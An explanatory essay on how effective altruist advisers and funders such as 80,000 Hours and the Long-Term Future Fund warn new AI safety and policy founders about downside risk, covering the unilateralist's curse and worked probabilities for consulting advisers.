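# Downside-risk warnings in effective altruist career advice and project funding

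## What downside-risk warnings are and who gives them

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then do it. Its career advisers and grantmakers have long warned newcomers that a well-meant project can leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. People in the movement call the chance of this the project's downside risk, and they worry about it especially in work on artificial intelligence.

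In 2019, concerns about downside risk extended even to a small meeting. Organizers had announced a three-day "unconference" in Blackpool, where participants would set the schedule, on strategy for AI and existential risk. They asked that everyone who came have some earlier involvement in the subject. David Kristoffersson, chief executive of the research organization Convergence, planned to attend and still had to respond to the concern that the event might do harm. He expected no particular downside risks, and argued that if this meeting was too dangerous to hold, the AI strategy discussions at the movement's own conferences should stop too. He also mentioned that someone had proposed a strategy-focused AI Safety Camp, a program in which teams of novices do research together, and had received mixed reactions from experts.

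Nobody here was building an AI system or lobbying a government. The thing at issue was a weekend of talk.

### The movement, its advisers and its funders

Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare. Others are longtermists, who care most about the far future and so focus on existential risks, which are events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing such a disaster. Longtermists supplied much of the field's early money and staff, so the advice that circulates among them has mattered a good deal to anyone with a new idea for AI safety work.

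Much of the published advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that writes career guides and offers free one-to-one career advice. Its advisers can discourage people from founding projects but cannot stop them. The nonprofit set out its warning at length in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which describes global health as a relatively safe field and AI policy and strategy as perhaps the riskiest field 80,000 Hours recommends.

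Funders can do more than warn, because they also decide which projects get money. EA Funds distributes donations through several specialized funds. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), makes mostly small grants to individuals and new projects, chiefly on AI risk. The fund's list of grants for April 2019, *Long Term Future Fund* (2019), includes $20,000 to Connor Flexman for independent research, $25,000 to Johannes Heidecke to help aspiring AI alignment researchers become productive, and $70,000 to Ozzie Gooen for forecasting infrastructure. A typical borderline case in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the fund's later account of applications it narrowly accepted or refused, is a six-month stipend for someone to continue AI safety research alone. These applicants are just starting out, often with no employer to vouch for them, so a fund manager's opinion of the risks can settle whether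 their project happens.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a far larger grantmaker. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and it funds established organizations as well as new ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which several recommenders assess applicants. Its money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Applicants can approach all of these funders, but the funders are not entirely separate. Asya Bergal, who posts on the movement's online forum as abergal, described herself there as both a program associate at Open Philanthropy and chair of the LTFF.

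A warning may reach a founder as a published article, a remark in a forum thread or a refused grant. A refusal may reflect the worries of someone the applicant has never met. Sam Hilton, a longtermist who had worked on British policy and had applied to the Long Term Future Fund, wrote *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022). In a reply to the post, Bergal wrote that on borderline policy grants she often relied heavily on the advice of others in the policy world, weighted by how much she trusted their judgment.

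### Failure, wasted resources and harm

Suppose someone wants to start a course teaching civil servants about the dangers of AI. If they ask an experienced person about it and she shakes her head, she could mean quite different things.

She may think the course will fail because few officials will enroll. In that case, the founder would lose a year, but little else would change. 80,000 Hours compares this kind of loss to writing a novel that no one wants to publish, where the worst result is some wasted time.

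Or she may think that the course will work tolerably well, but that its money and teachers would do more good elsewhere. The loss is the gap between what the course achieves and what the same resources would have achieved without it. This gap can be large for a big organization, but for one person on a $25,000 grant it can hardly exceed what that person and the money would otherwise have accomplished.

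Or she may think the course will do damage. The founder might come across as naive, and the officials might conclude that people who worry about AI are cranks and refuse to meet a better-prepared group the following year. Bergal listed a very similar risk among the dangers of policy projects, along with pushing harmful policies and making an issue partisan. The loss can be much larger than the project, since even a cheap course can damage the reputation of an entire field.

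Waste and harm overlap more than the example suggests. 80,000 Hours defines harm as leaving the world worse than it would have been had you not acted, and by that test a decent project that draws money away from an excellent one does harm too. Its advisers therefore count diverting resources as one way to make things worse. The two judgments are still worth separating because they call for different responses. A funder deals with waste by comparing applicants and funding the best. Damage to a shared reputation also affects people who never applied for anything, which is why Bergal called others working in policy "genuine stakeholders" in her decisions. A founder who lives on savings and works alone wastes mostly her own resources, so nobody else has much standing to object to that, but others in her field may have some if she is about to damage their reputation with a government minister.

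People mix these judgments in conversation. The person who proposed the strategy camp heard mixed opinions from experts, and he also thought it would overlap with the existing camps, which already had strategy teams. Overlap is a reason to think the new camp unnecessary, but it isn't evidence that the camp would be dangerous. 80,000 Hours urges readers to distinguish the two concerns. If others who haven't thought much about a project find it unexciting, that is little reason to drop it, but a widespread belief that it would do harm is a strong reason. Funders can also combine the two concerns. Bergal said that none of the policy applications she remembered the LTFF rejecting had seemed to offer a huge benefit and that they also carried some downside, so neither consideration had to be decisive alone.

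A project can have real downside risk and still be worth doing. A project with a 90% chance of doing one unit of good and a 10% chance of doing five units of harm yields, on average, 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4 units of good. If the possible harm were ten units, the average would be −0.1. People therefore learn little from hearing that a project "might do harm" unless they also know how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much good the project might do. In a field as young as AI safety, those estimates are guesses, and sensible people guess differently.

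### The unilateralist's curse

Such differences create another problem when anyone can go ahead without the others' consent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyzed it in a 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, published in a journal in 2016 as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Most think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many others could have done so and had not.

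The model behind these stories is short. An initiative has a true value, V*, which is negative if the initiative is harmful. Nobody can observe V*. Each of N people sees V* plus a random error of his or her own, and acts if the total comes out above zero. A person misjudges a harmful initiative when the error is big enough to outweigh the harm. If the probability of that is p for each person, the probability that a given person correctly holds back is 1 − p, the probability that all N hold back is (1 − p)^N, and the probability that at least one goes ahead is

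P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose ten people are each considering the same harmful project, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. With two people it would be 19%, and with twenty, 88%. To reduce the risk from the group of ten to the 10% that a single person poses, each member's chance of error would have to be only about 1%.

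Everybody in this example means well, and nobody is especially rash. Their errors are symmetrical, so the ten are right on average. But the person with the highest estimate decides, and the more people there are, the further above the truth the highest estimate tends to be. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates the goods wins them and overpays.

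The 65% figure depends on three assumptions, which people who cite the curse in conversation don't always check. First, the ten people's errors must be independent. If all ten absorbed the same mistake from the same essay, either all of them will go wrong or none will, and the chance stays at 10%. If their errors partly overlap, the chance is between 10% and 65%. Second, one actor must be able to cause the harm alone. Leaking a dangerous finding fits this condition very well. Founding an organization fits it less well, because the founder usually needs a funder and some staff to agree, although if several funders could each pay for the project alone, the funders become the people counted in N. Third, all ten must be able to take the action and be considering it.

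Bostrom and colleagues also assume that an initiative's value does not depend on who undertakes it. That is reasonable for publishing a virus sequence but doubtful for a training course or a research group, where the same plan might do good under a capable founder and end in embarrassment under a clumsy one. A warning that a particular person is not ready to run a project may be sound, but it is not based on the unilateralist's curse.

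The formula also gives the chance that a project goes ahead if it is actually harmful. It doesn't show what share of proposed projects are harmful.

The three philosophers propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They might share their information first, take a majority vote, or defer to an existing institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they held off from recombinant DNA research until they could agree on guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. If people cannot talk to each other, each can require a higher estimate of the project's value before acting. In one version of the model, where the true values of initiatives and the errors in judging them are equally spread out, the best policy for two people is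 to act only if their own estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. For four people the threshold is a full standard deviation. Sharing information and allowing for the curse both work by changing people's estimates of the project. The philosophers describe deferring to a vote or an institution as "comply in action, defy in thought", because someone who defers can still believe that the majority is wrong.

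The curse works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If each of ten reviewers has a veto and a 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, a good project will be stopped 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a form of the same problem, and their examples include the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. The argument therefore counts equally against letting the most optimistic or the most pessimistic person decide, so it can't be a general case for caution.

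They also raise a historical objection to their own principle. Much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would probably have lost a vote among the people able to leak them. They answer that successful defiance may be easier to remember than failed defiance, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much obedience in more deferential ages. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a later reply, builds on the concession about history. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, explains that the curse depends on how people who act separately make their decisions, and does not afflict every such group, as is commonly believed. How much it should worry a would-be founder then depends on whether people in AI safety are already too timid or still too bold, which no formula can determine.

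### The complaint and the defense

Hilton complained that applicants to the LTFF had been told of high downside risks that nobody could specify, or of a veto by someone the fund would not name. He also doubted that funders weighed the risks of leaving such work undone. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 post by a field-builder at the research training program MATS, argues that grantmakers across the whole field have held back young organizations, sometimes deliberately, and so made founding one unattractive.

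Bergal argued in the fund's defense that a badly run policy project can hurt other people's policy projects, and said the fund sometimes withheld information to protect the privacy of the person who provided it. Oliver Habryka, who assessed applications for the LTFF, agreed with the 2025 post that many more people should start organizations. But he guessed that encouraging young founders in general would mostly produce companies that sell vaguely safety-related products to the big AI labs and make matters worse.

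## The 80,000 Hours list of ways to do accidental harm

Bergal's worry in 2022 that one clumsy policy project could spoil things for everyone else was already a familiar idea. Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel had explained it in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which 80,000 Hours published on October 16, 2018 and has since revised. The article describes six ways to do harm by accident, and the current version also gives seven precautions. The EA Forum wiki entry *Accidental harm* recommends it alongside Sam Hilton's 2019 post on managing risk in policy work. Hilton later complained about the LTFF's vague warnings. *How Good Intentions Can Backfire (And How to Avoid It)*, published by Christians for Impact, closely adapts the 80,000 Hours article for religious readers and warns that even careful and prayerful people can make things worse.

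80,000 Hours tells people to look for important problems that few others work on, which are also the problems where a mistake does the most harm. Setting back an important cause is worse than setting back a trivial one, and early entrants to a neglected field have more influence over its direction.

### Fragile fields

Wiblin and Lempel worry about accidental harm mainly in what they call fragile fields. These are young fields with poor feedback and an unsettled reputation, where one group's mistake can set back everyone in the field.

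Global health is relatively safe by this test because the field is enormous, most people accept that it matters, and researchers can often measure whether a program worked. If a charity distributes mosquito nets badly, someone can count the malaria cases afterward, and nobody will conclude that malaria is an invented problem. The charity can still do harm, but it is unlikely to seriously damage the whole field.

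In AI policy and strategy, people dispute whether the problem is real, the field has no settled reputation, and it is hard to tell whether a given piece of work helped. One of the field's main goals is to get groups with conflicting interests to cooperate, so a blunder can give an opponent something to use against everyone in it. Outsiders also tend to judge a problem by the people who work on it when experts have reached no consensus. 80,000 Hours also counts information that would be dangerous if it spread and a run of unexpected good luck as signs that a field is fragile. As of August 2026, it still thought AI policy might be the riskiest field it recommends.

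Funders had similar concerns. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls AI risk a challenging cause in which it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. It gives the example of publicity, which in its view had already contributed to inaccurate portrayals of the risks. Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer ranked the fields the same way when they spoke about accidental harm at EA Global (2018), the movement's conference, in London later that October. They thought it fairly hard to damage global development as a whole and much easier to do more harm than good in AI policy.

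Dalton explained the condition about good fortune in terms of regression to the mean: effective altruism seemed to be doing much better than social movements usually do, so a random shock was more likely to drag it down than to push it up. This argument applies only while the movement is doing better than average, and if its fortunes fall below average, the same reasoning implies that a random shock should help. Founders also don't act at random, so the argument is stronger against careless projects than against well-planned ones.

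A field's legitimacy and reputation may also become more settled as it grows. Growth does much less to make policy work measurable or remove conflicts of interest, so AI policy could become respectable but remain fragile in those ways.

### Six ways to make things worse

Wiblin and Lempel warn that people can make things worse while appearing to help. They imagine a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian, so a passerby who was about to call an ambulance doesn't. The patient might have done better with an experienced doctor.

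The most obvious route to accidental harm on the list is poor judgment, where someone takes on a project that is too difficult and makes a mistake that a more competent person would have foreseen. 80,000 Hours' usual example of a harmful social program is Scared Straight, an American program that took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime. As Vollmer told his audience, evaluations showed that it increased crime. The list excludes plain bad luck, where someone makes the best available decision and it goes wrong anyway.

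A novice working on extinction risk is more likely to misjudge what is safe to talk about. Someone who learns that terrorists could turn a new technology into a weapon may alert the public to put pressure on politicians, but mostly end up alerting the terrorists. Novices also underestimate how much damage a quarrel can do. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who realized in 1847 that doctors could save patients' lives by cleaning their hands. Infections in his unit plummeted. But after misunderstandings and political fights in the hospital, his colleagues came to regard him as a crank and he lost his position. Doctors there stopped washing their hands, and thousands of patients died over the following decades. Wiblin and Lempel think doctors might have accepted his idea much sooner if he had explained it more clearly and had better relations with his colleagues.

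A mistake can harm the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it, because outsiders may judge a whole field by the members they have heard of. The article gives the example of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was making money to give it away on effective altruist principles, and prosecutors charged him with fraud that December. 80,000 Hours calls the collapse a huge setback for the reputation of every area he had claimed to help.

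Most reputational harm is much smaller. A founder with a new idea might visit every sympathetic millionaire before thinking through the obvious objections. The donors turn the founder down and become less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea. Mediocre work can also harm reputations. A researcher with five papers in top journals may look better than one with the same five plus ten that nobody would publish, and a young field can look worse to a promising student who reads one of its weaker papers first. Wiblin and Lempel caution against taking this too far, since they don't think the ideal researcher would stop publishing after one excellent idea to protect the field's image. They suggest that authors who are in doubt can share their work privately with a chosen group.

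The London talk and the article differ on how much a project's size matters here. 80,000 Hours says a low-profile project is unlikely to attract much attention if it fails, so larger projects should face more vetting. Vollmer thought reputation was particularly important for small projects, because journalists might treat even one of them as representative of the entire movement. Both can be true, since few small failures become news but those that do may spread widely. For an ordinary new project, which few journalists will hear of, 80,000 Hours' view seems the better guide.

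Projects also divert money and staff that might have done more good elsewhere. The danger is greatest when the founder is an unusually good salesperson or exaggerates the project's impact, and when donors can't tell which projects are best. 80,000 Hours suggests comparing a project with another plausible use of the same resources. People in international development often use GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, as that baseline.

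Dalton was less worried about this because funders and recruits also consider whether a project is a good idea, which provides a check on the founder's judgment. He was happy with a norm that projects should just try to raise money and hire people. Vollmer mostly agreed, but made an exception for founders charismatic enough to win support they don't deserve. He also pointed out that some projects bring in new people and money, so they may take little from anyone else.

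Lock-in happens when people make a poor choice early and cannot easily undo it. When 80,000 Hours was new, it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, for example in finance, to donate much of the income. Its staff thought this was a good option but weren't confident it was the best, and they took the chance of easy publicity. 80,000 Hours reports that many people still think earning to give is its top recommendation, although it has said otherwise several times. Most people who hear of a group give it very little attention, so their first impression tends to last. Journalists often draw on what earlier journalists wrote. The early message also affects who joins the group, because it attracts recruits who already agree with it.

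A project can also crowd out others before it has done any work. 80,000 Hours staff believe that announcing their plan to research careers delayed others in the movement from starting something similar. The worst case is when the announced project comes to nothing. Several people told 80,000 Hours they did not want to start a local effective altruism group because their area already had one, and then the existing group became inactive.

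The least visible way to do harm is to make coordination harder. Each newcomer to a small field takes up some of the time of the people already there, who have to stay informed about one another's plans, and trust is harder to maintain in a group that keeps growing or changing. New people may well be worth the added difficulty, but 80,000 Hours thinks it raises the bar for expanding a small cause. Dalton gave the example of Intentional Insights, an organization that wanted to get involved in effective altruism and did a lot of marketing he described as spammy. He thought one of the larger harms it caused was the time that senior staff at big organizations spent working out how to persuade it not to do harmful things.

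### The elimination rule and the other precautions

The first precaution 80,000 Hours gives is to eliminate any option that might have a big negative impact, and then pick the one with the most potential from those that remain. A big negative impact here means setting back the field or leaving matters much worse than before, not just failing.

Suppose a founder is choosing between a training course, a newsletter for researchers and a national media campaign about AI risk. The campaign would reach by far the most people, but it could also give millions of them a bad first impression that nobody can correct. Under the rule, the founder drops the campaign, however good its best case, and chooses between the other two.

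A simple estimate of expected value might have favored the campaign. Wiblin and Lempel answer that when an option has both big downsides and big benefits, you can only conclude that the benefits are larger if you get the details of the estimate right, and the estimate is probably wrong. They add elsewhere that the option that looks best is usually less good than it looks, because it may rank first partly due to an unusually large error. Options with big downsides are also often controversial, and a failure may damage other people's reputations as well as the founder's.

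The rule works well when a safe option has nearly as much promise as the risky one. It helps much less when every option could go badly, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the options with the most upside often have the biggest downsides too. A founder in AI policy, the field where the rule ought to matter most, could apply it and rule out every option. The word "might" also makes the rule very broad, because a determined skeptic can imagine how almost any project could end in disaster. Without a minimum probability, people could use the rule to reject nearly any project they already disliked.

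In such cases 80,000 Hours tells readers to reason more carefully, and the other six precautions are meant to help. One is to avoid being a "naive optimizer", someone who pursues a single goal so aggressively that they sacrifice whatever is harder to measure. It gives the example of British hospitals that faced a penalty if patients waited longer than four hours, some of which asked ambulances to drive more slowly. A founder who cares only about the number of people on a mailing list can make a similar mistake. 80,000 Hours suggests looking at a plan from several reasonable points of view and choosing actions that look good from most of them, or very good from one and roughly neutral from the others.

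In its advice on humility, 80,000 Hours distinguishes a person's own impression from the view they hold after considering what others think. It recommends forming both, but usually acting on the second in high-stakes decisions. For a risky project, this includes consulting informed people in the field. Small tests and private discussions leave more room for eccentric ideas. 80,000 Hours also recommends building expertise, usually by spending at least one to three years in an area before leading anything risky, except in emergencies such as COVID-19.

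Another precaution is to follow cooperative norms by being honest, keeping agreements, and compromising with others who work on the same problem. If someone lies to prevent factory farming, the whole campaign may gain a reputation for dishonesty, making its other members less effective. 80,000 Hours allows for exceptions, such as some civil disobedience, but wants much stronger evidence before anyone makes one.

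People should also choose projects that match their abilities. Someone who runs a few university events needs little vetting, but someone who campaigns for a major change in government policy needs a lot. This precaution can also encourage people to act, since 80,000 Hours says people who already have the right skills and contacts should probably take on the risky projects that others should leave alone.

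The last precaution is to avoid actions that are hard to reverse. Growing quickly is one of these, since an organization that has hired too many people can shrink only by firing some of them. The authors think people are more likely to overestimate than underestimate the value of growth, because a founder sees the benefits directly while some of the downsides fall on the rest of the field.

Dalton and Vollmer gave much of the same practical advice, but they were more concerned with improving a project than with ruling it out. Dalton thought founders could avoid many of the harms and should ask both whether to do a project and how to do it well. Vollmer admitted that he had asked for a lot of feedback and then carried on with his original plan. Dalton also favored a majority vote among people who could each act alone, and said that requiring unanimity would mean doing too little, whereas in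 the current article a significant minority who expect serious harm is enough to stop a project.

### What changed after 2018

*New article*, 80,000 Hours' October 2018 announcement, quotes an introduction in which Wiblin and Lempel already refer to six routes to harm and call extinction risk a fragile field. They explain the danger in terms of important problems and neglected ones. The current introduction adds influence as a separate reason for care, because people's mistakes matter more when they have more of it. It also reassures readers that they needn't stick to sure things, since anyone who wants a large impact has to make some bets against conventional wisdom.

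The advice on experience became less specific. An earlier version, excerpted by Giving Compass, a website for donors, said that preparing to lead a project in a particularly complicated area "can take five years or more". The current text says only that it can take longer than one to three years. A newcomer who read the older wording could have concluded that AI policy was closed to them for five years.

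The most conspicuous addition is FTX. 80,000 Hours must have added it in December 2022 or later, because the passage mentions the fraud charges. It made the warning about reputation much more concrete by giving readers an example of one person damaging an entire movement. The current examples of naive optimizers also begin with someone who tries to earn as much as possible to donate it, and ignores reputation, character and cooperative norms. 80,000 Hours doesn't name Bankman-Fried there, but many readers will think of him.

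But FTX is an odd example to give someone who wants to start a small AI safety group. Bankman-Fried did his damage while running a very large company, and prosecutors accused him of fraud. His case supports the warnings about influence, dishonesty and cutting corners for a good cause. It is weak evidence about whether an honest beginner with a $25,000 grant is likely to embarrass the field.

### How good the examples are

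Scared Straight is the best-supported example because researchers evaluated the program. It shows that a well-meant project can do the opposite of what its founders wanted, and that people may not notice until someone measures the results. But it provides little evidence about the fields that most worry the authors, which are new and fragile and have no way to tell success from failure. Crime prevention is an older field, and the evaluators could discover the harm only because they could measure crime. Nobody can run a similar test on a decade of AI policy work.

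It is unclear whether Semmelweis did harm overall by the test that 80,000 Hours uses, which compares what happened with what would have happened if he had done nothing. Without him, his colleagues would presumably have continued not washing their hands. He saved patients while his practice lasted, and when his colleagues abandoned it, they returned to where they had started. He did harm overall only if he delayed doctors' acceptance of handwashing by enough to outweigh the lives he saved. That is possible, but 80,000 Hours doesn't show that it happened.

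A supporter of new projects could draw a different lesson from the Semmelweis story, since Semmelweis was an innovator who was right when the experts around him were wrong. Wiblin and Lempel even include doctors who don't wash their hands among their examples of people who do harm through poor judgment. If Semmelweis had needed his colleagues' approval first, he might never have started. The story is good evidence that bad communication can waste a good idea, but it gives little reason to leave decisions to experienced people.

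The evidence on earning to give comes from 80,000 Hours, which made the mistake itself and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Still, it is one group's recollection, and the authors admit that lock-in is hard to notice because nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. Dalton used what seems to be the same episode to illustrate a different problem. He thought that people had simplified the early career advice into "everyone should earn to give", and by 2018 were simplifying it in the other direction, into "no one should". If the message could reverse within a few years, it was not very firmly locked in, at least inside the movement. Outsiders may have kept the first impression for longer.

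The remaining routes to harm rest mostly on reasoning and a few anecdotes. Resource diversion follows almost by definition, since a person who takes one job can't do another, but the size of the loss depends on what that person would have done instead. The claim about crowding out rests on 80,000 Hours' belief that others would have started a similar project sooner, and on several conversations about local groups. Intentional Insights is one example of an organization that used up a lot of senior people's time. None of this evidence shows how often new projects do such harm, and the length of the list is not a measure of the danger.

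Most of the mechanisms can also work in a project's favor, and Dalton and Vollmer discussed these benefits at much greater length than Wiblin and Lempel did. A founder gains skills even from a modest project. A group that tries a new method produces information that others can use. A capable person who speaks first about a subject can set a good tone for years, which Dalton called positive lock-in. He and Vollmer also described "drift", where a borderline project in one year makes a slightly worse one seem acceptable the next, but they noted that a new project might instead move people toward something better. Neither the article nor the talk includes an estimate of the overall effect of founding more organizations, which would have to count both benefits and harms.

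### Established groups and cautious readers

Vollmer said at the outset that the points applied to existing organizations as much as to new ones, and one of the article's examples supports him. 80,000 Hours says crowding out has become a larger concern as it has concentrated on its own priorities, because its existence might discourage others from researching careers in areas such as global health. An established group can also hire more people and raise more money than a beginner, so it has more opportunity to divert both from better uses. A large group's mistakes also get more publicity.

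Inexperience is the main exception, since newcomers are more likely to miss a danger that people in the field already know about. But 80,000 Hours points out that as people succeed, others become less inclined to doubt them and more afraid to criticize them. It recommends structures that limit the role of the leader's own judgment. The advice to work for an established organization and learn the views of established players does little about this problem, because the leaders of such organizations are the least likely to hear criticism. If the six routes are a reason to question a new project, they also apply to an established group's plan to double its staff.

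Wiblin and Lempel worried from the beginning about who would listen. They expected cautious people, who least need the advice, to be "the ones most likely to take it to heart". A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose 50 careful people and 50 rash ones are each considering one project, and 5% of the careful people's projects would do harm, compared with 20% of the rash people's. On average, 12.5 of the 100 projects would be harmful. Now suppose a warning deters 20 of the careful people and only 5 of the rash ones. The expected number of harmful projects falls by 2, to 10.5, but 23 harmless projects are also lost, and the harmful share of those that remain rises from 12.5% to 14%.

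The warning could still be worth giving. If each of the 23 lost projects would have done one unit of good, the warning does more good than harm when the average harmful project it prevents would have done more than 11.5 units of harm. That may be true in a fragile field, but it would be much harder to believe in global health, which is a good reason for the article to stress that the risks vary by field. The warning would also have a better net effect if it changed how people run their projects instead of stopping them.

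At the end of the London talk, Vollmer tried to deal with this problem by telling the audience that those who thought themselves unusually likely to coordinate well and notice possible harms should probably go ahead. Dalton said, a little glibly by his own account, that being in the room was a good sign. These remarks may have reassured some capable people, but rash founders are quite likely to overestimate how well they coordinate, and anxious founders to underestimate it.

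Wiblin and Lempel also write, in their passage on crowding out, that it is bad when qualified people find a gap and do nothing because they assume others are handling it or hope somebody better will come along. They remind young readers that the world isn't full of supremely competent adults who already have everything under control, and that anyone reading the article can probably help. So a founder may do harm by going first or by waiting, and which is worse depends largely on whether a better person is about to act. Wiblin and Lempel suggest asking around for similar plans and getting honest advice about one's own fitness for the project.

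## Asking experienced people before starting a project

If a project could do serious harm, 80,000 Hours recommends that the founder show the plan to other informed people in the field and then, if possible, try to agree with them on how valuable the project is. If a significant minority of them still expects it to do significant harm, the founder should drop it. This procedure is meant to avoid the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic person no longer decides alone.

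Only predictions of harm count toward that minority. Suppose a founder asks ten people about a plan to brief legislators on AI risk. The founder can carry on if four of them doubt that any legislator will read the briefings, but should stop if the four instead expect the briefings to be so clumsy that legislators stop meeting anyone who works on AI risk. 80,000 Hours also asks founders to notice how sure an adviser is, and to be a lot more cautious if someone trustworthy is convinced that the project would be very harmful.

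80,000 Hours doesn't say how large a significant minority is, or who counts as informed. It suggests judging advisers by their track record more than their credentials, and says that a large number of non-experts can easily be more accurate than a few experts. The founder still chooses the advisers, so someone could ask ten admiring friends and claim to have followed the procedure.

### Time in the field first

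A founder also needs to know enough people to ask. 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason to work in an area for at least one to three years before taking on "higher stakes or independently led projects". In that time, newcomers learn the main issues and points of view and meet their future advisers. 80,000 Hours suggests starting at an established organization that can supervise their work. Those who can't find training or contacts may do better to stick to safer problems and methods.

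When newcomers to a fragile field spot an approach that nobody is using, 80,000 Hours tells them to try to understand why more experienced people have left it alone. The approach may be a promising gap, but others may have tried it and failed, or they may be avoiding it because of a flaw that the newcomer can't see.

80,000 Hours' suggestion to wait one to three years before leading a project independently is a general opinion, and it is loosely worded. Taken literally, it covers even the few university events that 80,000 Hours thinks need little vetting. The wait makes most sense for projects that could hurt other people's work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career review about developing talent and infrastructure for the field, says readers don't need any specific experience or credentials. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the newcomer first takes a job in somebody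 else's program, but a reader who wants to start a program could easily take either one as the answer to whether they should wait.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started the AI safety group Apollo Research, agreed in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that it is normally much smarter to join an existing organization and get mentorship there. He thought AI safety was an exception at the time because existing groups could not absorb all the capable people who applied. He thought founders could begin with a trial in which two to five people worked together for half a year on independent funding and disbanded if it went badly. Such a trial would give them some of the experience that 80,000 Hours wants founders to have, and for most research projects it would carry little risk.

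### Ten advisers and three objections

Consulting advisers stops good projects as well as bad ones. Suppose a founder asks ten advisers, who judge independently, and drops the project if at least three call it harmful. Each adviser has a 20% chance of calling a sound project harmful and a 60% chance of calling a harmful project harmful. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how well advisers in AI safety judge whether a project is harmful.

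If q is the chance that one adviser objects, the chance that the project survives is

(1 − q)^10 + 10q(1 − q)^9 + 45q²(1 − q)^8,

where the three terms are the chances of no objections, one objection and two. For a sound project q is 0.2, and the terms add up to 0.107 + 0.268 + 0.302, or about 0.68. The rule therefore stops about 32% of sound projects. For a harmful project q is 0.6, the sum is only 0.012, and the rule stops about 99%.

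The results change a good deal with the number of advisers and the number of objections it takes to stop the project.

| Advisers | Objections needed | Share of sound projects the rule stops | Share of harmful projects the rule stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 49% | 94% |
| 10 | 1 | 89% | over 99% |
| 10 | 3 | 32% | 99% |
| 10 | 5 | 3% | 83% |
| 10 | 6 | 1% | 63% |
| 20 | 3 | 79% | over 99% |
| 20 | 6 | 20% | over 99% |

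A founder who asks twenty people and still stops at three objections will abandon most sound projects, so the founder should treat the "significant minority" as a proportion. Stopping at six objections out of twenty blocks fewer sound projects and lets fewer harmful ones go ahead than stopping at three out of ten. A newcomer who knows only three people in the field, and gives up if one of them objects, will abandon about half of all sound projects. The majority vote that Max Dalton favored in 2018 would let nearly all sound projects go ahead, but also more than a third of harmful ones.

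Whether the rule of three in ten is worth using depends on how many proposals are harmful and how harmful they are. If 10 proposals in 100 are harmful, the rule stops all or nearly all of those 10, along with 29 of the 90 sound ones. It does more good than harm if the damage from the average harmful project would have been at least three times the good from the average sound one.

A founder who drops a project because exactly three of ten people object is probably giving up a sound one. A sound project draws exactly three objections about 20% of the time, and a harmful one only about 4% of the time, because a harmful one usually draws more. If the founder started with a 10% chance that the project was harmful, three objections should lower it to about 2%. Four would raise it to 12%, and five to 46%. On these numbers, stopping at three objections is worthwhile only if the possible harm is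 more than 40 times the possible good.

This result depends heavily on how readily the advisers object. If they wrongly called a sound project harmful only 5% of the time, the same three objections would raise the chance of harm from 10% to about 31%. It therefore helps to ask advisers how often they call projects harmful and what they said about earlier ones.

### When the advisers talk to each other

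The ten advisers may well not judge independently, especially if one respected person gives an opinion first and the rest follow. If all ten end up sharing one opinion, no better than any one of them would have formed alone, the rule stops 20% of sound projects and only 60% of harmful ones. If they share one opinion half the time and judge independently the other half, it stops 26% of sound projects and 79% of harmful ones.

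Shared errors can also mislead a founder about how strong the evidence is. With the error rates above, one objection should raise the founder's estimate of the chance of harm from 10% to 25%. If nine more people repeat that objection, the estimate should stay at 25%, even though ten objections would feel overwhelming.

The second step of the procedure, trying to agree on the project's value, encourages this kind of conversation, which can also correct mistakes. One adviser may know that a similar project failed five years ago, or that the official everyone is worried about has retired. Suppose that after discussion the ten advisers always agree, and that they wrongly condemn only 5% of sound projects and correctly condemn 90% of harmful ones. They would then stop far fewer sound projects than ten independent advisers, but would also miss more harmful ones. A founder can get some of the benefits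 of both independent judgment and discussion by asking each adviser for a written opinion before any of them talk.

### The EA Project Platform

In late 2018 Brendon Wong and Benjamin Pence had a working prototype of a website where effective altruists could list and evaluate projects and look for money, volunteers and co-founders. Wong asked for comments before launching it in *Requesting community input on the upcoming EA Projects Platform*. To guard against harmful projects, he already planned to show the site only to members of the movement, and he thought other funding organizations would probably be able to delay or reject worrying proposals before they appeared.

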